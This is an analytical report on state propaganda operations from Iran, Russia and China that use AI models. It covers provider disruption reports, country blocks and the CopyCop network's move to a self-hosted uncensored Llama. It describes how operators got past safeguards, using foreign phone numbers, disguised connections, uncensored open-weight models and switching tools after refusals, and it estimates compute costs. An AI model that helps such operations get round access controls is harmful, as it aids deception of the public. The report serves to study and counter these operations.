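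The most recognisable videos show Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu as Lego figures, set to rap songs performed by an AI-generated voice. A group called Explosive Media makes them and describes itself as independent and run by students, though its representative told the BBC that the Iranian regime is a "customer". The representative told the New Yorker that AI lets the group finish a two-minute video in about 24 hours. Tasnim, a news agency controlled by the Revolutionary Guards, reposted the videos almost as soon as they came out. Recorded Future considers the propaganda likely state-backed, even if the state did not produce it. The models used for the pictures and the voice are unknown.

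The origin of other videos is also unclear. On 1 March Iran claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, while an AI-generated video showing the ship on fire circulated online. State media circulated "Khamenei Is Back", an anime-style film in which Mojtaba Khamenei finds his dead father's ring in the rubble, then launches missiles at Washington. The broadcast shows that officials liked the film, but not whether they commissioned it or which software its makers used.

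In one case, a state broadcaster may have aired AI-generated video without using an AI model itself. During the protests of January 2026, Iranian state media aired a video of government supporters lining an enormous flag, taken from a TikTok post that TikTok had labelled as AI-generated. Keeping the broadcaster's staff away from every video generator would not have prevented this, because anyone in the world could have made the clip. Suspicion of such material also led people to dismiss genuine photographs of pro-government crowds as AI-generated.

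Cyabra, a company that analyses disinformation, found 47 fake accounts posting AI-generated videos of American military funerals, distressed soldiers and grieving families. Hundreds of the videos seemed to come from two or three prompts, which suggests that one team made them. Cyabra does not identify the model used. The team could have used an American hosted model through a virtual private network, a Chinese service or an open-weight model on its own machines.

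The wartime videos therefore do not prove that the country block failed, or that it drove Iranian propagandists to open-weight models. A provider could determine whether its own model was used by comparing the videos with its records, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with text.

### What the country block achieved

Despite the block, three Iranian state institutions used Claude, and the Bogus Bylines operators used ChatGPT. According to Recorded Future, Google reported in February 2026 that the Iranian hacking group APT42 was using Gemini to develop malicious tools, and in April a hacker persona probably tied to Iran's intelligence ministry reportedly used ChatGPT to refine a script for deleting databases.

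The Iranian operation Storm-2035 continued after OpenAI banned its accounts. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) announced a ban on Storm-2035 accounts that had written about the US presidential campaign and other topics without reaching a meaningful audience. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) reported five more accounts, whose articles and tweets appeared on sites and profiles linked to Storm-2035 and to another Iranian operation that OpenAI had already disrupted. By June, OpenAI (2025) was banning Storm-2035 again, this time for composing short comments in English and Spanish, usually a dozen at a time, for X accounts that posed as local residents. The network was still active in 2026, and within a day of the first strikes on Iran it switched from topics like Scottish independence to openly supporting the regime.

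These reports cannot show how many Iranian propagandists the block stopped, because providers only write about people who got in, not those who gave up at phone verification. The cases show that determined state institutions can get past the block, but it may still discourage less determined ones.

The block did make access somewhat harder. Anthropic documents that its users had to obtain foreign phone numbers and disguise their connections, but does not say what the numbers cost, how long registration took or whether earlier attempts had failed. The extra burden was probably small for people who run fake social media accounts, because they often need both for that work anyway.

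The block may also have made the users easier to notice. An account with a foreign phone number, a disguised connection and prompts in Persian looks odd, although many ordinary Iranians who want to use Claude would look the same. Anthropic does not say that evasion of the block helped it find the accounts.

A block can also deprive investigators of a clue by giving every user in the country a reason to hide their location. Instagram's public account information placed the "Hoskins" persona in Iran, and X's showed a connection through its "West Asia android app", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Both contradicted his claim to be an American freelancer. If OpenAI had served Iran openly, the operators might have left it the same clue. They might equally have hidden their location anyway, since they had more to conceal than their country.

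The block's most plausible benefit is that it gives providers simple grounds for a ban. Helping an invented journalist pitch an article breaks the rules against deception wherever the user lives, so the block adds little there. But if the ICCO user had asked Claude only to plan a state funeral, which involves no deception, Anthropic would have had no obvious conduct rule to apply. To rely on the sanctions against Iran's government, it would first have had to establish that the user worked for a ministry. Under the regional rule, it only needs to know that the user is in Iran. Anthropic does not state which rule it relied on when it closed the three accounts, so this advantage remains undocumented in practice.

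## What the provider reports prove about scale and reach

Only an AI company can match a published post to the account that generated it, so provider reports are the best evidence that state propagandists use hosted models. They are much weaker evidence of how many propagandists do so, or how many people see the results.

### What each company counts

OpenAI published its first findings with Microsoft in February 2024. From October 2024 to February 2026 it published a collection of cases every four months, and it has since published shorter reports on one or two operations at a time. OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) gives a total of more than 20 operations and deceptive networks between January and October of that year. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI reported over 40 networks. Its publications of February, June, August and October 2026 describe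 12 more cases: nine influence operations, two scams, and one apparent attempt to recruit American officials and analysts.

These figures do not show that abuse is growing. A running total can only rise, and the pace of new cases seems to have been flat or falling. OpenAI reported more than 20 cases in most of 2024, roughly 20 in the following year, and 12 in those four publications of 2026. It may have caught fewer operations, or it may be describing fewer of them at greater length.

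Anthropic publishes less often than OpenAI. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 labelled groups for Anthropic's September 2026 report, including hackers and ordinary criminals as well as propagandists. One label covers three Iranian institutions, while another covers an operation run by one man in Bangui. OpenAI's "networks" also vary in size. Two of its February cases each involved a single account, while in others it mentions "a cluster" without giving a number. Adding or comparing the two companies' totals therefore makes little sense.

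Google reports periodically on how government-backed hackers and propagandists use its model Gemini. It also publishes a bulletin that counts the YouTube channels and other accounts it has removed for coordinated influence operations, but the people behind them may not have used AI. Microsoft covers AI misuse mainly in its yearly Digital Defense Report, alongside fraud, ransomware and other threats. Neither company's reports give a total comparable to OpenAI's.

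Anthropic (2026) also tries to measure "uplift", meaning how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of the harm an actor did. This is more useful to know than how many groups the company banned. But Anthropic's staff can only observe what the actor did with Claude, so they have to estimate what the actor would have done without it.

### Why news sites and radio earn the highest grades

OpenAI and Anthropic grade many of their influence cases on Nimmo's Breakout Scale. The table covers cases from 2026 that seemed to serve Russian, Iranian or Chinese state interests, including some in which the provider could not identify who the operators worked for. Johnson reports OpenAI's grades for the two October cases. According to Bot Mutiny, the operation graded Five was the first of those OpenAI had disrupted to receive that grade.

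| Operation | Provider and month | Grade | Widest spread the provider found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark (Russia) | OpenAI, October | 5 | Fact-checks and official denials in Latin America |
| Bogus Bylines (Iran) | OpenAI, October | 4 | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Radio scripts in Bangui (Russia) | Anthropic, September | 4 | Daily broadcasts on a local station |
| No Bell (Russia) | OpenAI, February | Low 4 | Articles on African news sites |
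| Fish Food, linked to Rybar (Russia) | OpenAI, February | High 3 | X and Telegram accounts, many with tens of thousands of followers |
| Three state institutions (Iran) | Anthropic, September | 3 | Several platforms, through sympathetic channels |
| Burke Institute promotion (Russia) | OpenAI, August | Low 3 | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |
| Tech and Tariffs (China) | OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), June | 1 | Posts on X with little or no response |

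All the operations graded Four got their material into news outlets or onto the radio, as Nimmo's definition requires, but they didn't necessarily have larger audiences than those graded Three.

OpenAI's February cases show that an operation with a small audience can get a higher grade than one with a large audience. No Bell, the operation behind the invented Dr Godsin, had very little following on social media. One of its Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none. But OpenAI found 53 articles under Godsin's name and graded the operation a low Four because the articles had appeared on African news sites. Rybar has a far larger following, but Fish Food, the operation linked to it, got only a Three because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet repeat its material.

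A private campaign defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, also got a low Four in the same report. Its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but some of its articles seem to have run on regional news sites.

An established outlet brings an article its reputation as well as its followers, and other journalists may pick the story up. A radio station also reaches people who never use social media. But providers seldom know how many people read or heard a given item. Most followers of the outlets that ran Bogus Bylines articles may never have seen them, and Johnson notes that the stories often drew few comments or reactions.

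Dark Clark's grade is harder to interpret. Johnson links it to the fact-checks and official denials that the operation provoked, such as the Bolivian government's denial of a fake recording about the water supply. Nimmo's Category Five requires a celebrity or politician to amplify the material, but a denial spreads a claim while telling people it is false. The recording also appeared during anti-government protests, when officials may have answered even a fairly small rumour. The denials show that people noticed the claims but don't show whether many believed them.

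The Five is also poor evidence about the reach of AI-written text, because Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports. OpenAI said that the two October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier.

An operation's grade can be wrong when it relies on what the operators claim about themselves. In 2024 OpenAI put the Russian operation Stop News in Category Three because of its apparent partnerships with other organisations. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, and other researchers later showed that these partnerships were probably fictional, and OpenAI (2025) acknowledged this. The operation's main X account for Africa had 172 followers.

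### Seven tweets from one prompt

In the Rybar case, OpenAI could compare the reach of tweets generated from a single prompt. The main user generated seven, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views, and the account that posted it had over 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views, from an account with 827 followers.

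OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than AI authorship. The comparison supports this, at least for differences within the batch. A model wrote all the tweets, so that cannot explain why one did thousands of times better than another.

Follower counts may not explain the whole gap in views. The larger account got about one view for every four followers, and the smaller one about one for every 15. X's recommendation system, the time of posting or the wording of the tweets could account for the rest. OpenAI counted the followers on 26 January 2026, which may have been some time after the tweets appeared.

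The comparison can't show whether AI text spreads better or worse than text written by people. To test that, the same accounts would have to post comparable tweets of both kinds, ideally assigned to accounts at random. OpenAI only had one batch of AI tweets. Views also don't measure persuasion, which researchers have to test in experiments.

Even so, the example suggests that Rybar found it harder to get an audience than to produce text. When OpenAI published its first report on influence operations in May 2024, Nimmo made a similar point in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, saying that AI can increase output and improve translations but does not solve the problem of distribution. AI might still help indirectly by making it easier to keep an account active for years while it gains followers, an effect that a comparison of individual tweets would miss.

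OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, because it suggests that the social media accounts matter more than the company's product. That is a reason to be careful about generalising from six tweets, though not to reject the view counts, which anyone could have checked on X.

### What the reports leave out

To estimate how common state propagandists are among a provider's users, a researcher would need to know how many accounts the provider examined, how it chose them and how many propagandists it missed. The case reports do not include this information. If a company found 10 operations in one year, then doubled its investigative staff and found 20 in the next, the number of propagandists using its model might not have changed.

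The companies also choose which cases to publish. Johnson writes that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above One or Two. Yet OpenAI rated at least six of its 2026 influence cases Three or higher, including the campaign for Rudnev. Influence operations may have become more effective, OpenAI may have graded more generously, or it may have preferred to publish the more striking cases. The published reports do not provide enough information to choose between these explanations.

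Attributions are also often too vague to show whether the users were under sanctions. OpenAI typically writes that accounts "likely" or "very likely" originated in a particular country, which is enough for a ban but doesn't establish who employed the users. OpenAI did not name a state employer in any of its six cases in the table, so the evidence does not support counting them as six sanctioned entities.

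Outsiders can check some of what the companies publish, as the Council on Foreign Relations did with the Burke Institute's list of experts. But only OpenAI has the prompts and connection records, so nobody else can confirm that ChatGPT wrote a particular comment, or that the person who asked for it was in Russia.

No provider can see everything an operator does with other companies' models. The No Bell user asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use in Gemini, and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that Stop News had generated video prompts apparently meant for other models. OpenAI knew about this only because the users generated the prompts in ChatGPT.

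A refusal can look more effective than it was, because the provider may not see what the user does next with other tools. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI learned this because the user came back. If the user had moved permanently to another model, OpenAI could easily have concluded that the refusal had stopped the campaign.

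The campaign had little visible effect. OpenAI found YouTube videos with single-digit views and a meme with 108 views, although it had probably seen only part of the activity. According to the user's report, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

### When the provider is the target

OpenAI had a direct stake in the subject of its June 2026 report on Chinese influence operations. One group of accounts was attacking new data centres, which the company needs, and OpenAI linked the other group to a campaign against the company itself. The report is therefore a useful test of whether a provider's interests affect what it publishes.

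OpenAI called the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its members wrote prompts in Chinese. They posed as Americans on X, where they posted comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, alongside links to genuine news stories about a power grid operator's auction prices. OpenAI thinks they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad, but the model refused to write personal attacks on one of them, Li Ying.

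The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Its users asked for cartoons that showed Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping. One user described the accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. The users' vocabulary suggested a connection to China's public security system, but OpenAI could not identify the institution they worked for.

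OpenAI linked the second group to X accounts that claimed ChatGPT had exposed their users' data. It says the claim was false and that its models did not write the posts. Its evidence for the link is mostly the accounts' public behaviour. Accounts making the claim reposted material from the Tech and Tariffs group, and accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours. This is reasonable evidence of coordination, but it is harder for outsiders to check because X has suspended the accounts that quoted the tweet.

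OpenAI did not exaggerate the results. It gave the second group the lowest possible grade and found no sign that either group had gained much genuine engagement. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* noted that, by OpenAI's own account, the efforts achieved "basically nothing". A low grade partly serves a provider's interest, since it also suggests that its product did little harm. But a company that wanted to blame China for opposition to data centres would be unlikely to stress how few people saw the posts.

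OpenAI's own interest shows more clearly in what the report emphasises. The company describes data centres as a foundation of American technological leadership and argues that an operation against a company like itself "should raise concerns". It compares the case to Chinese campaigns against rare-earth mining companies, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant had documented. The comparison may help explain the operators' motives, but it has no bearing on how influential the posts were. The report runs to 14 pages, compared with three for No Bell, an operation that got articles onto several news sites.

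OpenAI also applies the grades a little loosely. It describes Category One as activity on a single platform and gives this grade in its discussion of Tech and Tariffs. It does not grade Data Center Bandwagon separately, although it says that this group's posts appeared on several platforms. Under Nimmo's definition, that would put the group in Category Two even if nobody read the posts.

Press coverage can give such a report more political weight than its findings justify. OpenAI's findings do not support the headline of SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*. The article itself says the posts got little attention and cites a Gallup poll in which more Americans would oppose a data centre near them than a nuclear power plant. A resident who objects to a new data centre because of her electricity bill may now be accused of repeating Chinese propaganda,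 even if she never saw any of it.

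## Investigations of propagandists who run their own models

A propagandist who runs a model on his own machine leaves no requests on a provider's servers, so investigators rely on the articles he publishes, the web pages he leaves exposed, his own remarks and sometimes stolen files. The best-documented case is CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites. It very likely used OpenAI's models in early 2024, and by 2025 it had probably moved to an altered version of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. There is also some evidence, mostly from documents that one user pasted into ChatGPT, that Chinese police units run open-weight models.

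### CopyCop's first AI-written articles

In March 2024 Recorded Future noticed a network of websites, which it called CopyCop, posing as local news outlets in the United States, Britain and France under names like the Miami Chronicle and the London Crier. Its report *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) ties the sites to John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Russia in 2016. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) describes him as a former sheriff's deputy who became a fixture of Kremlin propaganda. Other investigators use the name Storm-1516 for the wider operation, which also spreads faked videos through friendly influencers.

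The operators filled the sites mostly with articles copied from outlets such as Fox News, Al Jazeera and the French newspaper La Croix. They had a model translate the articles and add a political slant, and software then seems to have published the results every 60 minutes. Some images still had Russian file names, which led the investigators to the original articles on the Russian site Gazeta.

The operators also mistakenly published some of their instructions to the model. More than 90 articles on one British-themed site contained a request to rewrite the text "taking a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration". Other articles included notes from the model about the tone it had been asked to use, or the phrase "an AI language model".

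Recorded Future concluded from these and other markers that the network had very likely used OpenAI's models. The leaked instructions prove that a model wrote the articles, but they are weaker evidence of which model it was, because anyone can give the same instructions to any model. Stock phrases are not conclusive either, since developers often train other models on ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI could have settled the question by searching its records for the published text.

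The investigators found the network without the model's records. Several sites shared security certificates, and all of them sent visitor data to the same tracking server. That server assigned each site a number, so the investigators tried the numbers in order and found twelve valid ones. This method works just as well against an operator who hosts his own model.

By March 2024 the sites had published more than 19,000 articles, but the stories that spread furthest were a much smaller number written by people. One claimed that Ukraine's president had bought a former home of King Charles, and a single social media post about it got over 250,000 views in a day. The AI-written articles probably served mainly to make the sites look like working newspapers, so that an invented story would seem to come from an established source.

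### A server in an apartment

The first official account of the network's own AI equipment came in December 2024, when the U.S. Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise and its director, Valery Korovin. In *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia*, the department accuses the centre of using generative AI to produce disinformation about the American election on behalf of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The centre had built a server that held both the AI tools and the material they produced. The GRU helped pay for the server, at least 100 websites, and the rent of the apartment that housed the server.

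The Treasury does not name a model or say that the centre used open weights. The "generative AI tools" on a server could simply send requests to a hosted model, but it would make little sense to pay to build and maintain a dedicated machine only for that. The Washington Post had reported on the server two months earlier, and Recorded Future credits the newspaper with finding that the server probably ran an uncensored version of Llama 3.

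According to the Treasury, the centre built the server "to avoid foreign web-hosting services that would block their activity". That reason concerns web hosts, not AI providers. A web host can take down a fake newspaper whether a person or a model wrote it, so the centre might have wanted its own server even if no chatbot had refused its requests.

The centre built its server before it was sanctioned, so those sanctions cannot have caused the move. But the GRU and the centre's founder, the nationalist thinker Aleksandr Dugin, were already under American sanctions. American providers were therefore forbidden to work for the GRU's benefit, whoever held the account.

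In November 2026 hackers published a large set of files from Dougan's computers. The files include chats, emails and a reconstruction of a program Dougan wrote to spread AI-generated articles in bulk, according to *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026), an investigation by the German outlet Correctiv. Dougan's work for the centre went back to 2021, when it wanted him to look after the website and video streams of a planned foundation. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that an associate, Yuri Khoroshevsky, sent him proof of payments for his fake websites in 2022 and 2023. Earlier press reports had identified Khoroshevsky as a member of GRU Unit 29155, which carries out sabotage and political interference.

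These files strengthen the link between Dougan, the centre and the GRU, for which the evidence had largely been the American government's claims. Some caution is warranted because the files came from an anonymous source, who acknowledged that they were incomplete. Correctiv checked samples against other data, and one person whose email appeared in the files confirmed sending it to Dougan. The payment records concern the websites, so they do not show who paid for the AI server. Dougan's program is good evidence that he automated publication, but such a program can take its text from a hosted model as easily as from a self-hosted one.

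### Two candidate models

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) uses several clues, none conclusive alone, to try to identify which model the network was using.

At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an uncensored version of Llama and said he had asked the news agency TASS for articles to train it on. That June he told French television that he did not depend on commercial AI services. The broadcast showed code of his that restarted Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. Investigators also found a login page for Open WebUI, a chat interface often used with locally run models, at a web address linked to him.

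In February 2025, one of the fake American news sites published an article that included model output giving a knowledge cutoff of January 2023. Recorded Future judged that the closest match to this date and to Dougan's description was a Llama model with eight billion parameters and a cutoff of March 2023. It named the two most popular uncensored versions of that model on public download sites, Dolphin and Lexi, as the likely candidates.

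The evidence that Dougan hosted his own model is strong, since his statements, his code and the login page all support it. The evidence that it was a Llama model is reasonable, though it depends heavily on his word. The identification of the models as Dolphin and Lexi is little more than an informed guess. He is more likely to have used a popular model, but he could have downloaded a less popular one or altered a model himself. Models' answers about their own knowledge cutoffs are also often wrong. Recorded Future calls the two models "likely" in its summary, but in its detailed analysis it says only that one of them is "potentially" in use.

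Removing a model's refusals to make it uncensored can also make it worse at following instructions. CopyCop's operators seem to have had trouble getting articles in the structured format their software needed. Some sites published the model's requests for clarification instead of news articles. One supposed exclusive about a Russian attack plan ended with a note that "the tone is objective and factual".

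These mistakes are hard to blame entirely on the new model, because CopyCop made similar ones when it was apparently using OpenAI's. In both periods the operators published text that nobody had read. A better model might have produced fewer odd notes, but a person checking the articles would have caught nearly all of them.

The network grew after the move. Recorded Future counted more than 300 new sites in the first nine months of 2025, and the operators added content in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. But of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own invented stories or received a mention on social media. The other 29 published only rewritten news.

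By hosting their own model, the operators avoided relying on an AI company that could cut them off, but much of their other work still depended on Western companies that could do the same. Recorded Future traced the 35 American-themed sites to a server address belonging to the US company Akamai, and most of the sites hid that address behind Cloudflare, which is also American. The operators registered French sites with Gmail addresses.

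### Identifying a model from its text

An outsider who has only the published articles can look for text the operators meant to delete, or compare the articles with text from known models. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites. For comparison, they used 2,385 articles by human journalists from the group that publishes the newspaper Ouest-France. Both collections covered the year to December 2025.

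They first used a language model to search for leaked instructions and similar traces, which turned up on 50 of the 84 sites. In 115 articles, the generated text included comments on the model's task or source. Another 81 were written in an assumed role, such as an expert with over 30 years' experience, and 42 had English phrases left in a French text. Together these make up about 9% of the articles.

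The counts are approximate because the researchers did not check their detector against human-labelled articles. Some of the English phrases may have an innocent explanation. For example, an invitation to subscribe and receive new posts by email is standard text on many sites built with WordPress, which CopyCop used.

The most revealing leak was a checklist at the top of an article about Jeffrey Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell, which listed the model's ten instructions and how it had carried out each one. They included rewriting the article in French, removing references to other media, condemning Emmanuel Macron and Ukraine's leaders, and speaking well of Vladimir Putin. Another was to dwell on France's economic problems if the original article mentioned them, which, according to the checklist, it did not. The finished article praised Putin's "clear-sighted and objective vision", although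 he had no part in the story.

This checklist shows what the operators wanted far more directly than an analysis of style could. Icard and colleagues argue that the operators applied such instructions systematically, and other measurements fit this. For instance, sentences containing quotations were about a third as common as in the ordinary press, as one would expect if the model had to remove references to other media. But propagandists often leave out sources without such instructions, and only one article contained the full checklist.

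Icard and colleagues also found that nearly 10% of CopyCop's articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper articles. They treat this as further evidence of machine generation, but it is weak evidence, because a person who copies and pastes also produces repeated sentences, and a model told to rewrite each text should produce fewer of them. The overlap is better evidence that the sites shared a supply of articles.

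To identify the model, Icard and colleagues used a method called RAIDAR. It assumes that a model asked to improve a text will change less if a model wrote it, because the text already has the sort of wording that models prefer. The researchers asked seven models to rewrite every article in both collections, using seven different instructions such as "Polish this text in French". They then scored how similar each rewrite was to the original:

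similarity = 1 − (number of single-character changes ÷ length of the longer text)

If an article and its rewrite are both 1,000 characters long and it takes 300 changes to turn one into the other, the score is 0.7. An identical copy scores 1. If a model that Recorded Future suspects did write CopyCop's articles, its rewrites of those articles should score higher than its rewrites of the newspaper articles.

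| Rewriting model | Family | Changed CopyCop's articles less than the newspaper's? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 3 | Yes |
| Dolphin (uncensored) | Llama 3 | Yes |
| Lexi (uncensored) | Llama 3 | Yes |
| Mistral | Mistral | Yes, with the largest difference |
| Zephyr | Mistral | Yes |
| Qwen | Qwen | No clear difference |
| Gemma | Gemma | No, it changed them more |

All three suspected models matched the prediction, but so did two that nobody had suspected. The closest match was a model from the French company Mistral. The operators may have used a Mistral model for some articles, or Mistral and Llama models may simply produce similar text. The test cannot distinguish Dolphin from Lexi, or either of them from ordinary Llama, which still refuses some requests.

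The comparison has other weaknesses. The two collections differ in politics, sources and quality as well as authorship, and any of these might affect how much a model changes. The source of an article explained only about 2% of the variation in scores that other factors left unexplained. All seven models have open weights, so the test cannot rule out ChatGPT or another hosted model. A more informative experiment would have each candidate model, including some hosted ones, rewrite the same French news articles under the leaked instructions, and then test whether the method can identify which model wrote each version.

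The text evidence, together with Dougan's statements and code, leaves little doubt that a model generated CopyCop's articles, and makes a Llama model a good candidate.

### What 19,000 articles a month would require

CopyCop's output would have needed very little computing power. The 19,000 articles that Recorded Future counted in March 2024 were a cumulative total. Ten sites that each published one article an hour would produce 7,200 a month. A machine that could write 19,000 articles a month could easily have met the network's needs.

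Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The French articles that Icard and colleagues collected averaged about 250 tokens, so 19,000 articles of that length would total about 4.75 million tokens. To write them in a 30-day month, which has about 2.6 million seconds, the model would have to produce about 1.8 tokens a second, or one article every 136 seconds.

An eight-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming graphics card. The card has to read the whole model from its memory for each token it writes. A card that reads 1,000 gigabytes a second could write at most about 62 tokens a second when working on a single article, about 34 times the required speed. Real speeds are lower, partly because the model also has to process the original article and the instructions.

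The rewriting experiment gives a more realistic estimate. Icard and colleagues recorded how long each model took to rewrite about 5,000 articles seven times each (roughly 35,000 rewrites) on a single data-centre graphics card. The last two columns below are calculated from their totals.

| Model | Total hours | Seconds per rewrite | Hours for 19,000 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexi | 52.9 | 5.4 | 29 |
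| Llama | 138.0 | 14.1 | 74 |
| Dolphin | 148.7 | 15.2 | 80 |

A month has 720 hours, so even the slowest of the three would be idle almost 90% of the time. If the articles were four times as long, Dolphin would need about 320 hours, still less than half the month. If each of the 300 sites that CopyCop set up in 2025 published an article every hour, they would need 216,000 articles a month, which one or two such cards could generate.

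A machine that draws 500 watts for 80 hours uses 40 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $8 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The operators would also have to buy or rent the card and find someone who could maintain it.

Proofreading the articles would have cost far more than generating them. Even at one minute each, checking 19,000 articles would take 317 hours, or about two full-time jobs. This may explain why CopyCop published so many of its model's mistakes.

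### Why CopyCop moved

CopyCop is the best-documented case of a propaganda operation moving from a hosted model to its own. It is less certain that this was displacement, meaning a move to another model because of a refusal, ban or block, since the network might have had other reasons for wanting its own model.

Cost was probably not one of them. If each article required 1,250 tokens, including the original text and the instructions, and a provider charged $1 per million tokens, 19,000 articles a month would cost about $24. The GRU, which was already helping with the rent on an apartment, could presumably have afforded that.

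Refusals are a more plausible reason, but there is little evidence for them. In early 2024 the model, apparently one of OpenAI's, slanted thousands of routine news articles as the operators wished, though it sometimes added notes about what it had done. It might have refused to invent a crime by a politician, but people seem to have written most stories of that kind.

Dougan himself complained about bias. He told the Moscow round table that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news" and that Russia needed to train models from its own perspective. A hosted model might have taken Russia's side when asked, but he wanted one that did so by default. Downloading Llama did not remove the bias, because Meta had also trained it largely on Western material. But he could train the downloaded model further on TASS articles, if the agency supplied them, without showing them to an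 American company.

Fear of being cut off is the motive with the best official support, because the Treasury gives it as the reason for the server. The Treasury was writing about web hosts, but the same worry would apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI does not serve Russia, and in May 2024 it began publishing its bans of Russian operations. A network that published every hour could suddenly lose its supply of articles if OpenAI closed its accounts. No public evidence shows that OpenAI had closed CopyCop's accounts, so the operators may have stopped using ChatGPT before OpenAI could ban them.

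OpenAI can read what its customers write, which would concern an intelligence agency. But Dougan let a French television crew film his code, and his sites published their own instructions, so he was a poor choice if the GRU wanted secrecy. Self-hosting also has its own risks, since Dougan had to protect his files himself and his computers were hacked.

The operators most likely made the move because they wanted a model that they could adapt and that nobody could take away. If so, access restrictions were part of the reason, even if no particular ban or refusal caused the move. The move did not reduce the number of sites or languages.

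### Chinese police units and the Takaichi campaign

The evidence about Chinese open-weight models comes mainly from a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 he asked for help with a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later he came back with a report on a campaign that had gone ahead. He also asked ChatGPT to edit regular reports on what he called "cyber special operations" against the government's critics at home and abroad.

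When he made his request in October, he already had a draft plan. OpenAI describes six parts, including hostile comments about Takaichi, complaints from fake foreign residents and anger over American tariffs. The later report covered five of the six and left out Inner Mongolia, where Takaichi had criticised China's human rights record. The refusal therefore denied him some advice, but he already had most of the plan.

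It may have slightly lowered the campaign's quality. The operators' first hashtag called Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont" in awkward Japanese, and a more natural version appeared in November. A good model could have corrected the phrase at the start, but so could a Japanese speaker. Neither version attracted much attention, and the tweets OpenAI found typically got no engagement.

OpenAI could not determine which model, if any, replaced ChatGPT. One account that used the hashtag posted five cartoons and labelled four of them AI-generated, but they did not seem to come from OpenAI's models. The operators could have made them with a hosted Chinese service or an open-weight image model, or taken them from someone else. The campaign continued after a refusal, but the case does not show that its operators moved to a self-hosted model.

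The user's other documents provide some evidence of self-hosting, describing AI run on local machines to monitor and profile people, translate, write content and prepare internal paperwork. One monthly report stated that teams in his province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two open-weight language models from China, and YOLOv8, an open program that recognises objects in pictures. OpenAI could not confirm this, but it seems plausible, since the models are free and OpenAI had previously found other users in China who wanted to use open-weight models to monitor social media. However, an officer reporting to superiors may want to seem up to date, and "experimented" could mean anything from a brief trial to daily use.

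If the report is accurate, it shows that the teams used Chinese models, but nothing in the documents suggests they did so because ChatGPT had refused their requests or banned them. Chinese police have good reasons to choose Chinese models even without American restrictions. The software is made in China, works well in Chinese, and can run on machines that handle confidential files.

In the documents, the user also claimed that 300 people in his province worked on influence operations and that his unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. The unit already had plenty of text, so a larger audience would probably have helped it more than a better or less restricted model.

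The user kept returning to ChatGPT even though his colleagues apparently had their own models. He may have found that it wrote better reports or was more convenient. He was clearly less concerned about secrecy than one might expect, since he gave OpenAI, an American company, detailed accounts of covert police operations, which it published.

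## Experiments on models as propaganda tools

How much a propagandist loses by relying on open-weight models depends on whether they comply with his requests, increase his output, and produce content that persuades people. Researchers have mostly tested these factors separately, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Anthropic's models, for example, rarely comply with requests to spread state propaganda but are among the most persuasive in conversation.

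### Willingness to spread state claims

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tests models on current propaganda. Its monitoring system collects about a million items a week from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state outlets, covert sites attributed to those states, and the accounts of officials and diplomats. Software extracts specific claims and removes duplicates. A model rates how harmful each claim would be if it were false and many people believed it, and GPT-5-mini checks the claim against mainstream news and fact-checking sites. The researchers keep the harmful claims that this check does not confirm as true, and use 50 new ones each week. Because the claims keep changing, developers cannot simply train a model to refuse a fixed list.

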